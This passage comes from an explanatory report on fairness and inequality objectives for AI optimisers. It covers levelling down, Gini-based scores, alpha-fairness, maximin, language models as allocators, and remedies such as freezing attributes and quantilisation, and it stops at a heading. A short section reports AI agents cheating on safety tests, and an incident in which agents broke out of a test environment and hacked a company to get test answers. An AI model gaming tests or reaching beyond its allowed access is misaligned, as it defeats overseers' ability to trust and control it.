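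When the workers had not practised first, Yang and colleagues' own planner taxed the lowest bracket more heavily than the US schedule did. The less skilled workers still had higher incomes than under that schedule, because they sold more resources to the skilled ones.

### Contracts and competing governments

Tłuczek and colleagues studied contracts in which a principal offers other programs a share of what they produce. Their second experiment gave a clearer result. In it, two agents collect coins on a grid, and the principal decides what fraction they may keep. The table shows averages over five training runs.

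| Principal's objective | Variance of wealth | Total wealth | Equality score, 1 − G | Poorest party's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 |
| None: agents always keep two thirds | 17.9 | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 |
| Profit plus a large bonus for what agents produce | 6.9 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 5.7 |
| Profit minus the variance of wealth | 13.7 | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 |

The principal that optimised only for profit produced the lowest variance in wealth, because it drove the economy to collapse and left hardly any wealth to differ. A designer who compared the four principals by variance alone would choose this one, although the poorest party ended up with negative wealth. Because the Gini coefficient measures differences relative to the mean, it ranks this principal last.

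The principal with the variance penalty did well by every other measure. It matched the total wealth of the fixed contract and raised the poorest party's wealth from 11.2 to 14.7. Including an inequality measure alongside profit therefore helped the worst-off in this game.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments that tax their own households and compete for capital, which moves towards governments that tax it less. Each government maximises (1 − G) times the logarithm of output, where G is the Gini coefficient.

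Guo and colleagues use the logarithm to keep the numbers in a convenient range, but it removes the protection against levelling down. In the earlier example of four people holding 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, destroying 10 of the richest person's units lowers equality times the total from 75 to 72.5 but raises equality times the logarithm of the total from 3.45 to 3.62. The problem gets worse as output grows. Annual output in the simulated economies is around 5 million, so a fall of about 14 per cent lowers its logarithm by only 1 per cent. A government would score higher after such a loss if the equality score rose by slightly more than 1 per cent.

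The trained governments did nothing so drastic. Guo and colleagues compared four training methods. With five governments, their own method produced the lowest inequality (an income Gini of 0.29) and the lowest output (5.21 million, compared with 5.64 million for the most productive method). But its households consumed almost twice as much on average as the most productive method's, partly because they saved less.

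The comparison gives only average consumption and Gini coefficients, so it is harder to tell how the poorest households fared. Each government observes the average income, wealth and productivity of the richest tenth and of the poorest half of households, so a single household with nothing would barely affect its observations. The simulation ends early if inequality, capital or household wealth breaks set limits, which gives the governments a further reason to avoid extremes.

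### Classifiers that became fairer by getting worse

Levelling down is better documented in classifiers, programs that sort people or images into categories. Suppose a screening program detects a disease in 90 per cent of the patients who have it in one group and 70 per cent in another. If its designers require equal detection rates, the program can meet this requirement by detecting 90 per cent of cases in both groups, but also by detecting only 70 or 60 per cent in both.

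In 2022, Zietlow and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on image classifiers in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They found that the methods typically narrowed the gap between groups by making the classifier less accurate for all of them, including the disadvantaged groups the methods were meant to help. Accuracy fell most for the group the classifier had served best.

Zietlow and colleagues' explanation is that researchers designed most fairness methods for small models, which cannot fit all of their training data. A small model has to make some errors, and a fairness rule can change which group they affect. A large neural network can fit almost every training image from every group, so it makes few training errors that a rule could shift between groups. The gap between groups appears only on new images, where a rule can more easily worsen results for the better-served group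 than improve them for any other. Of the methods they tested, only their own, which adds altered copies of training images, improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

These classifiers were also optimised for accuracy, so adding a second goal to the objective doesn't always prevent levelling down. Accuracy, like health or eyesight, is hard to transfer from one group to another.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued that the fault lies in how researchers usually define fairness. Most definitions compare groups with each other and ignore how well any of them does, so a developer who adopts one becomes a strict egalitarian, probably without meaning to. They proposed setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the minimum detection rate were 80 per cent, for example, the developer could comply only by improving the program for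 any group below that rate.

Later in 2023, Maheshwari and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Fair Without Leveling Down*. Their measure combines the gap between groups with their absolute performance. When they used it to reassess several popular fairness methods, none improved on a simple baseline. The gains that older measures had shown came from worse results for the best-served group.

Temkin's reply to the levelling-down objection could be made here too. Someone could hold that equal error rates have some value even when nobody benefits, for instance because a public service should not treat one group worse than another. But it would be hard to tell patients that a program now misses their tumours so that its error rates match across groups.

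### A redistribution rule trained on votes

Other experiments give a system a different objective and use inequality only to describe the outcome. The most relevant to medians is *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), in which Koster and colleagues trained a redistribution rule to win votes. A rule can win a majority vote while neglecting almost half of the voters, much as an optimiser can raise a median while neglecting almost half of the population.

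Koster and colleagues trained a program to divide money in an investment game. Each of four players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows and is then divided among them. The researchers first trained simulated players to contribute and vote as people do, and then trained the program to find the division rule that would win most of their votes. When human players compared the learned rule with standard ones, including equal shares and shares in proportion to contributions, a majority preferred the learned rule.

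The learned rule based payouts partly on the share of their starting money that players gave. A poor player who contributed nearly everything therefore did well, while players who kept most of their money got little back. This reduced the initial inequality and discouraged free-riding.

The rule did not sacrifice the poorer players, but it was unlikely to, because they were the majority. In the unequal games, one player started with more than the other three. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", in which a system trained on votes overlooks the needs of minorities. A game with three rich players and one poor one would be a better test of that danger, and of what a median target might do.

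### Studies that report the Gini without optimising it

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI system also allocates resources to human players, this time from a shared pool that lasts only if the players give enough back. The researchers compared the AI system with three fixed rules: equal shares, shares proportional to what each player returned, and a mixture of the two.

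The AI allocator produced a larger surplus than any of the fixed rules. It also produced less inequality than the proportional rule, although nobody had trained it to promote equality. It tended to share more equally when resources were plentiful.

The equal and mixed rules had lower Gini coefficients than the AI allocator, partly because the Gini was lowest after the players' welfare had collapsed and all of them got nothing. If the researchers had chosen an allocator by its Gini, they would have rejected the one that best sustained the pool.

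In Tłuczek and colleagues' coin game, by contrast, the collapsed economy had a very high Gini because some wealth remained and one party held most of it. If everyone has nothing, the formula for the Gini divides zero by zero, and researchers have to decide what value to record. If they record zero, an economy with no wealth left gets the same score as a perfectly equal one.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function that rises whenever any agent gains, so making some agents worse off without benefiting others can only lower it. As the parameter α increases, the function gives more weight to the agents with least. If one agent expects four times the return of another, its gains count for roughly a quarter as much when α is 1 and an eighth as much when α is 1.5.

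They tested it in two games in which AI agents collect apples. In the first, the apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. In the second, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, while the others can keep collecting.

In the first game, agents trained on the α-fair objective seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents trained by the same methods to maximise the total, and they shared the apples more equally. In the river game, they again shared the apples more equally, but they collected only minimally more, and an existing fairness method seemed to do better. Inequality usually fell as α rose.

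Training became less reliable when α was above 1. One of the two α-fair methods then departed from the pattern of falling inequality in the first game, and its harvest sometimes dropped sharply in the second. Xu and colleagues explain that a high α makes training depend mostly on the worst-off agents. If those agents don't find anything better, the learning signal for all agents becomes erratic. A designer who wants strong protection for the worst-off may therefore get a poorly trained system even with the right objective.

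### Language models as allocators

The systems described so far learned by trial and error in one game. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead had 20 general-purpose language models each share out work among 12 smaller models. In the study, each task counts as a benefit to the model that receives it, like an offer of paid work.

Shi and colleagues grouped general-knowledge and mathematics questions into 63 sequences of 50 tasks, so that the same recipients would tend to succeed throughout a sequence. The allocator chooses a recipient for each task and usually has to choose another if the first one fails. After every round, it sees the Gini coefficient (G) of the tasks handed out so far and the return, which is the number of successes divided by the cost of producing the answers. Its final score is (1 − G) multiplied by the return. The table compares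 the best and worst language models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality score, 1 − G | Return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose from those with the highest returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

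No language model scored as high as the rule of choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks, and 15 of the 20 scored below random choice. Most of them strongly favoured capable recipients. GPT-5-High's allocation was about as unequal as giving seven of the 12 recipients nothing and dividing the work equally among the other five.

These results do not necessarily reveal what the models value. Shi and colleagues kept only the three most recent rounds of history in each model's input, which may have made it harder to track who had gone without. Skill at conversation did not predict performance in this study. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on a popular leaderboard for chat models but came 19th out of 20.

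The rule based on returns outscored every language model, even though its allocation was as unequal as giving all the work to three of the 12 recipients. This shows a weakness in the score. Multiplying the return by 1 − G was supposed to prevent such a result, but a high enough return can still compensate for excluding almost everyone, because the return measures successes per unit of cost rather than the total that the recipients hold. The rule would have come first if its return had been 17 per cent higher.

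Small changes in the instructions also changed the allocations. When Shi and colleagues limited the length of the models' answers, the models favoured efficiency even more. Threats or temptations in the prompt could make them share more equally, though somewhat less efficiently. A language model might therefore behave quite differently when told to maximise a median than it does by default, but nobody has yet reported trying this. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may allocate differently.

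### Gaming by current models

Current models differ widely in how often they game their objectives. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

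## Which objectives remove the degenerate optimum, and at what cost?

Any objective that satisfies both monotonicity and the transfer principle divides a fixed total equally, so it cannot reward leaving half the population at the floor. This holds only if everyone benefits equally from each unit. If some people need more than others to reach the same wellbeing, objectives that satisfy both conditions can lead to very different allocations, and some give the neediest person nothing.

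### Why the two tests lead to equal shares

Suppose an optimiser can divide a fixed total in any way. Monotonicity rules out leaving any of it unused, because giving the remainder to someone would raise the score. If the whole total is divided unequally, somebody has more than the mean and somebody has less. The richer person can give to the poorer until one of them reaches the mean, which raises the score by the transfer principle.

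Each such transfer brings at least one more person to the mean, so a population of n reaches equal shares after at most n − 1 transfers. Starting from (10, 15, 20, 25, 30), this takes two transfers. The richest person gives 10 units to the poorest, and the fourth person gives 5 to the second. Since every transfer raises the score, equal shares score higher than any other allocation.

The tests are much less decisive when the optimiser cannot divide the total freely. For example, they don't rank (3, 3, 12) against (2, 8, 8), because no series of gains and equalising transfers leads from one to the other. Maximising the smallest holding selects the first allocation, while maximising the sum of square roots selects the second. *Decentralized Equitable Energy Access in Energy Communities* (2024) cites a relevant theorem by Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett. Roughly, all welfare functions that rise with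 everyone's utility, treat people alike and favour evenness give the same ranking wherever transfers alone are enough to determine it. For all other pairs, the ranking depends on which of these functions is used.

### The main families

In the table, x₁ is the smallest holding and xₙ the largest. "Weakly" means the score never moves in the wrong direction but sometimes stays the same when it should rise.

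| Objective | Formula | Monotonicity | Transfer principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Σ xᵢ | Yes | Weakly |
| α-fairness, with α above 0 | Σ xᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log xᵢ when α = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Kolm, with κ above 0 | −(1/κ) log[(1/n) Σ e^(−κxᵢ)] | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted sum, with positive weights that fall at every rank | Σ wₖxₖ | Yes | Yes |
| Mean of the worst-off m people, with m below n | (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m | Weakly | Weakly |
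| Maximin | x₁ | Weakly | Weakly |
| Leximin | x₁, then x₂ if there is a tie, and so on | Yes | Yes |

In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) use the weak form of the transfer principle when classifying objectives. Designers who rely on such a classification should check what it allows, because the plain sum passes the weak test even though it gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 100) the same score as equal shares.

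α-fairness adds up a concave function of each holding, meaning one that rises more and more slowly. The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced these functions to rank income distributions, according to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018). The sum of square roots is the case where α is 1/2, apart from a constant factor. As α grows, the objective approaches maximin.

Chen and Hooker complain that α is hard to choose because it has no meaning outside its formula. But α does imply a rate of exchange, in which a gain of one unit for a person with x units makes up for a loss of about (y/x)^α units for a richer person with y. A designer can therefore ask how much, at most, someone with 40 units should lose so that someone with 10 can gain one. An answer of 4 implies that α is 1, and 16 implies that it is 2.

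Chen and Hooker also find it anomalous that, when α is at least 1, equality can score no better than unlimited inequality. With α at 1, (10, 10) ties with (1, 100) and with (0.1, 1,000). They note that this doesn't happen when α is below 1, but lower values protect the poorer person less. With α at 1/2, (10, 10) ties with (0, 40), so a gain of 30 units for one person makes up for leaving the other with nothing. With α at 2, no gain to the richer person can make up for the poorer one falling from 10 to 5 or below.

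α-fairness also needs positive numbers. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if some values are zero or negative. This changes the priorities, however. Adding 10 to utilities of 10 and 40 makes them 20 and 50, and with α at 1 the rate of exchange falls from 4 to 2.5.

The Kolm family, one of three used in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026), avoids this problem because adding the same amount to everyone doesn't change how it ranks allocations. However, changing the unit of measurement, for example from pounds to pence, can change the Kolm ranking, but it doesn't change the α-fairness ranking. α-fairness therefore suits measures with a natural zero, such as consumption, while Kolm suits measures without one.

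The total multiplied by 1 − λG is a rank-weighted sum as long as λ is below the limit for levelling down. The mean of the worst-off share, the counterpart of expected shortfall, gives equal weight to everyone in that share and none to anyone else. Maximin gives all the weight to the worst-off person. Both choose equal shares of a fixed total, because the average among the poorest reaches the overall mean only if everyone has the same. But maximin ranks (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) equal to (10, 15, 20, 25, 30), so an optimiser could destroy half the wealth without lowering its score. Leximin prevents this because it ranks the second allocation higher.

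### Adding a floor to a median target

A designer who has to keep the median as a target can set a floor on what each person gets. If five people share 100 units and nobody may have less than 10, the allocation with the highest median is (10, 10, 26.7, 26.7, 26.7). Raising the floor by one unit lowers the highest possible median by two thirds of a unit, until everyone has 20. With any floor below 20, the best allocation for the median still leaves two people at the floor, but the designer has chosen how much they get.

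A fixed floor does not rise with the economy. If the total doubles to 200, the optimiser chooses (10, 10, 60, 60, 60), and the poorer two gain nothing. With a floor at half the median, the optimiser chooses (12.5, 12.5, 25, 25, 25) from 100 units and gives everyone twice as much from 200. However, this floor also falls when the median falls, so a designer concerned with survival needs a fixed minimum as well. If the total is too small to give everyone that minimum, no allocation satisfies the rule, and the designer has to specify in advance what should happen.

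*Decentralized Equitable Energy Access in Energy Communities* applies this idea to households that share electricity. It sets a minimum for the worst-off household while optimising a different objective. Chen and Hooker describe a general version, in which the optimiser maximises any objective subject to a lower bound on a welfare function.

Such a bound can be looser than it sounds. Suppose the optimiser must maximise the median while keeping the sum of square roots at or above 95 per cent of its maximum. It can still choose roughly (6.4, 6.4, 29, 29, 29), which gives two people less than a third of an equal share.

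### When one person needs ten times as much

Moving a unit of food from one person to another keeps total food the same but may change total wellbeing. Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of food to divide among five people, and its objective is based on their wellbeing. Four of them gain 1 unit of wellbeing from each unit of food, while the fifth, who has a serious illness, gains only 0.1.

The last column of the table uses the price of fairness, which *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) defines as (S − F)/S, where S is the highest possible total utility and F is the total under a fair allocation.

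| Objective | Units given to the fifth person | Wellbeing of the fifth person | Average wellbeing of the other four | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Mean × (1 − G) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Sum of square roots | 2.4 | 0.2 | 24.4 | 2% |
| Sum of logarithms (α = 1) | 20 | 2 | 20 | 18% |
| α-fairness with α = 2 | 44.2 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 40% |
| Maximin or leximin | 71.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 64% |

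In the α-fair rows, the fifth person receives 10^((α − 1)/α) times as much as each of the others. The optimiser gives them less than an equal share when α is below 1, because raising their wellbeing takes so many resources, and more when α is above 1, because they are so badly off.

The second row is the most surprising, since the mean multiplied by 1 − G passes both tests and gives the poorest person the highest rank weight, yet the fifth person still receives nothing. A unit of resource adds 0.1 to the fifth person's wellbeing, which raises the score by 0.036 at a rank weight of 0.36. Sharing that unit among the other four raises the score by 0.16. The fifth person would receive something only if the poorest rank had more than five sevenths of the total weight, and the optimiser would then switch directly to the maximin allocation.

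Maximising the mean of the worst-off two people also gives the fifth person nothing. That mean is 12.5 when the other four have 25 each, compared with 7.1 under maximin. These objectives remove the degenerate optimum when people benefit equally from resources, but they can still give nothing to someone who needs more resources for the same benefit. The α-fair objectives give that person something for any α above 0, although the sum of square roots gives almost nothing.

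### The charge against maximin

Maximin has the opposite fault, because it puts no limit on what the others must give up. If the fifth person gained only a hundredth as much from each unit as the others, maximin would give that person 96 of the 100 units and leave everyone with a wellbeing of about 1.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, makes this charge with a medical example. Some procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin appears to require these procedures, because any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to a better-off person, provided the loss does not leave the second person below the first. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that the principle discriminates against the legitimate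 needs of anyone who is reasonably healthy, well-off or talented.

Limiting what one person can receive does not help if the objective is plain maximin. Suppose the fifth person can use at most 30 units, which gives them a wellbeing of 3. The optimiser reaches the highest possible minimum by giving each of the others 3 units, and handing out the remaining 58 would not raise it. Leximin shares out those units too, so the other four get 17.5 each, but when no limit applies it gives up as much total wellbeing as maximin.

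John Rawls, the philosopher both critics had in mind, derived the principle from a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls argued that they would guard against the worst place, because a whole life is at stake and they have no reliable probabilities. Harsanyi and the economist William Vickrey had started from a similar position but concluded that people with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the highest average utility. In the example, that means choosing an average wellbeing of 20, with a one-in-five chance of nothing, over a certain 7.1.

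Arrow adds that Vickrey and Harsanyi's measure of utility already accounts for people's dislike of risk, so an appeal to risk aversion counts it twice. That is a good reply if the utilities come from people's choices between gambles, but an optimiser's wellbeing scores usually come from somewhere else, such as a medical scale or a prediction.

Rawls had two replies to the medical example. One was that maximin applies to the design of social institutions, not to individual allocations, and only to goods that any rational person would want, such as income. If the example is scored on income, maximin gives everyone 20 units. This reply defends Rawls's theory but doesn't help a designer who wants an objective for the individual decisions that Rawls excluded.

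The other reply was that such conflicts would not arise in practice, because improving the prospects of the better-off would also continuously improve those of the worst-off. Arrow thought this clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and the top rate of income tax at the same time. He also pointed out that if everyone's satisfaction did rise together, maximin and the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies.

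A more practical answer is to weaken the priority. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, want to favour the people in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost". They start from a formula by Hooker and Williams, in which uᵢ is a person's wellbeing and u_min the lowest:

(n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

The designer chooses a gap, Δ. Anyone less than Δ above the worst-off person counts as disadvantaged, as if they were equally badly off. Unlike α, Δ is an amount of wellbeing, so a doctor or an official can discuss what it should be.

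But the formula fails the transfer principle when there are three or more people, as Chen and Hooker show, and the failure is severe in the example. With Δ at 10, the optimiser gives all 100 units to one of the four healthy people. That allocation scores 130, compared with 100 for sharing the units equally among the four and about 76 for the maximin allocation. The degenerate optimum returns because taking wellbeing from someone whom the formula already treats as equal to the worst-off person does not lower the score.

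To repair this, Chen and Hooker maximise a series of functions, each of which gives extra weight to the next person up from the bottom. Once the procedure has fixed the fifth person's wellbeing at zero, the next function requires each of the other four to have at least 10. This protects those four, but the fifth person still gets nothing. The scheme works better when each person benefits less and less from extra resources, as in the medical example Chen and Hooker use to explain it.

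### An objective for human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) apply the transfer principle to power instead of income. They want a robot, their term for any AI agent, to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they actually have.

The robot first considers a wide range of possible goals for each person. A goal is an event that either happens or does not, such as reaching a particular place. For each goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would succeed if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they make and how others behave. It then calculates the person's power, W, in bits:

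W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, someone with a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever of the eight goals they choose has only 1 bit. Basing power on probabilities also limits each goal's contribution, so nobody can dominate the total by wanting something extremely strongly.

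The robot next combines everyone's power into one score. Heitzig and Potham require that score to rise with each person's power, to treat people alike, and to rank two outcomes without regard to people whom the choice doesn't affect. These conditions lead to a sum of some function of W. They add the transfer principle to discourage the robot from concentrating power in the hands of a few, which means that the function must be strictly concave. They choose

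f(W) = −2^(−ξW)

and set ξ to 1. This is a member of the Kolm family, apart from a final rescaling that does not affect the ranking. A person with no bits contributes −1, a person with 1 bit contributes −0.5, and a person with 2 bits contributes −0.25. No amount of power can bring anyone's contribution up to 0.

Reducing someone from 1 bit of power to none lowers the formula's sum by 0.5. Another person who already has 1 bit can add less than 0.5, however much power they gain, so the robot never benefits from taking away one person's last binary choice to give that other person more power.

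This protection can fail when the gains are spread over several people. If two others each go from 1 bit to 3, they add 0.375 each, or 0.75 in total, which outweighs the loss. A designer could protect the last choice against gains to everyone else in a population of n by setting ξ to at least log₂ n, provided the others all have at least 1 bit. For eight billion people, ξ would need to be about 33, which would bring the objective very close to maximin, with the drawbacks described above.

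People with many options receive less protection, which seems right. If the robot takes one option from someone who has 100, it can make up for this by giving two more to another person who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

The transfer principle applies here to bits, so it doesn't guarantee an equal division of resources. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot generally prefers to divide resources equally between two people, unless power rises much faster than resources. Suppose a person's power is the square of their resources. With 2 units to share, equal shares score −1, and giving both units to one person scores −1.06. With only 1 unit, equal shares score −1.68, and giving it all to one person scores −1.5. The robot would therefore be more inclined to concentrate resources when they are scarce.

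The full objective also discourages the robot from sacrificing people's power at one time for much more power at another. The robot does not always choose the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door blocked a human's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside. Only one human was present, so the experiment did not test how the robot would divide power between people.

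The formula also needs a fixed roster of people, because every contribution is negative, so dropping someone from the sum raises the score. Anyone who dies must stay on the roster and count as having no power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and who counts as human could arise in large settings, and they call for others to look independently for faults in the whole approach.

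### Learning who benefits

The examples so far assume that the optimiser knows how much each person gains from a resource. Pardeshi and colleagues study the case where it has to learn this. In their model, a decision-maker distributes k identical resources, such as visits from a health worker, among n people in each round, with at most one per person. The benefit to each recipient varies randomly around an average that the decision-maker does not know at the start.

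The decision-maker chooses each person's probability of receiving a resource. That probability times the person's average benefit is their expected benefit, and a welfare function combines these across people. If one resource is available per round and the fifth person again gains a tenth as much as each of the others, maximin gives that person the resource in 71 per cent of rounds.

The method keeps a range of plausible values for each person's average benefit. In each round, it chooses the probabilities that would be best if everyone's benefit were at the top of their range, allocates the resources with those probabilities, and narrows the ranges of the people who received one. Someone who has rarely received a resource still has a wide range, so a couple of disappointing results are not enough to rule them out.

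Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the total welfare lost by not knowing the benefits grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, apart from minor terms, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, the loss was greatest when k was well below n but not very small.

Their guarantee covers α-fairness, Kolm functions and rank-weighted sums, including the mean of the worst-off fraction. It does not cover the median, because it requires a concave welfare function. A concave function never scores the average of two allocations below the average of their scores. The allocations (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both have a median of 1, but averaging them gives (0.5, 1, 0.5), whose median is 0.5.

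The model leaves out some things that matter for people in need. It assumes the benefits stay constant over time and that receiving a resource harms no one. It also scores long-run averages, so it does not account for a long gap between one person's visits.

### Holdings, wellbeing and weights

A designer who scores holdings treats the ill person in the example as if they were healthy, and gives them 20 units. To score wellbeing instead, the designer has to estimate how much each person benefits, and every error in those estimates affects the allocation.

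Chen and colleagues show why the estimates are useful. They model an optimiser that selects people for a benefit, where one group is disadvantaged. As α rises, the optimiser generally selects more people from that group. In one scenario, the benefit is a mortgage, and a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with one because they might fail to repay it and lose their homes. However high α is, the optimiser then selects no more than two thirds of the group, a limit that an objective counting only loans would not impose.

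In practice, the measure of wellbeing may be another proxy. Chen and Hooker tested several objectives on 1,000 German credit records, using some to train a model and the rest as loan applicants. They measured each applicant's utility as the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted probability of repayment. Maximising the plain sum of utilities favoured older applicants, whom the model rated as safer. Maximising the sum of their logarithms treated older and younger applicants more equally but approved a smaller share of the money requested. If the model underestimated how likely a young applicant was to repay, the plain sum would also understate how much that applicant gained from a loan.

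Better measurement would still not determine the weights. In the example with the ill person, an α-fair objective can give that person almost any amount from 0 to 71 of the 100 units, depending on α. People also disagree about such trade-offs. In a survey cited by *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale*, participants choosing between allocations fell into two groups, one favouring total utility and the other fairness.

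John Nash derived the sum of logarithms, measured from each party's starting position, from a set of axioms about bargaining. His proof doesn't settle which objective to use, because, as Chen and Hooker point out, one of the axioms says that multiplying any one person's utility by a constant must not change the ranking, which excludes the comparisons needed to judge fairness. This is why the fifth person gets exactly 20 units under the sum of logarithms, whether they benefit a tenth as much as the others or a thousandth. A designer who relies on this proof to set α at 1 therefore accepts that greater need gives nobody a claim to a larger share.

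## What helps when the objective is still only a proxy?

A designer who has to keep a median target can still limit the damage by holding fixed whatever the target leaves out, revising the target as conditions change, restricting the AI system to fairly ordinary plans, or stopping it early. All of these measures need information that the median does not provide, such as whose needs are most urgent or which plans are ordinary.

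### Freezing what the target leaves out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot depletes every attribute its objective omits, but they prove that two remedies work. The first is to make the robot keep each omitted attribute at its current level. The proxy is then the human's utility function with those attributes held fixed, so any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in true utility.

If five people hold (10, 15, 20, 25, 30), a designer could freeze the holdings of the poorest two. The optimiser can then raise the median to at most 25, rather than 33.3. It reaches 25 with (10, 15, 25, 25, 25), which also slightly raises the sum of square roots. The proof does not fully cover this case, because a median is not the designer's utility function with some terms held fixed. The optimiser could instead choose (10, 15, 21, 21, 33), which raises the median to 21 but lowers the sum of square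 roots from 21.98 to 21.94.

This remedy requires a list of what the robot must not change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider that a hard problem, since the things people care about are presumably numerous and partly unknown. For a median target, a register of everyone's holdings would supply much of the list, but it would leave out people's health and the rules on who belongs on the register. Freezing also keeps the poorer two at 10 and 15 however much the economy grows. If the designer forbids only losses, the optimiser is allowed to raise their holdings, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

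### Revising the target

In the second remedy, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This is not enough by itself, because a robot could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute the objective doesn't mention only to free resources for one it does. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and it must not interfere with them. The human must mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of budget. Under these conditions, every step increases the human's utility until the most sensitive unmentioned attribute is as sensitive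 as one of the mentioned ones.

If the designer's utility is the sum of the square roots of people's holdings, it is most sensitive to the poorest person's holding. Suppose the designer can mention only one person at a time and names the poorest, who has 10 units. Even if the robot gives that person units taken from the person with 15, the sum rises until both have 12.5. Targeting the median in effect means naming the person with 20, whose holding ranks only third in sensitivity. If the robot gives that person units taken from the person with 10, the sum falls from the first unit.

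Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each review the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In the example, it first brings the people with 10 and 30 to 20 each, then those with 15 and 25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best possible state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

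A designer who knows everyone's sensitivity could have used the sum of square roots as the objective. Regular revision is more useful when people can recognise the most urgent need in front of them but cannot write a formula for every situation. The reviews also have to be frequent, because if the first one comes when the median has risen from 20 to 30, the poorest person already has nothing.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

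Quantilisation, a method devised by Jessica Taylor, limits how far an AI system can depart from ordinary behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises it. The method ranks plans rather than people, is unrelated to quantile targets, and works with any objective.

The designer begins with a base distribution, which gives the probability D(a) that an ordinary decision-maker would choose each plan a. The quantiliser ranks the plans by the proxy and keeps the best fraction q. It then picks one of those at random, with the more ordinary plans still more likely. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their new probabilities add up to 1:

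Q(a) = D(a) / q for plans it keeps, and 0 for the rest

A plan on the boundary gets only part of its share, so no plan's probability can exceed D(a)/q. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that officials drafting a budget would strip the poorer half of the population of everything. A median maximiser would choose that plan for certain, but if q is 1 per cent, the quantiliser's chance of choosing it is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000.

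No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, so expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. This bound holds for any kind of harm, even if the designer does not know what the harm is or which plans cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

A smaller q gives a higher median but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the effects of ordinary plans on the median are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the plans do hidden harm worth 0.01 units on average.

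| Fraction kept, q | Average rise in the median | Upper limit on expected hidden harm | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

### Where quantilisation fails

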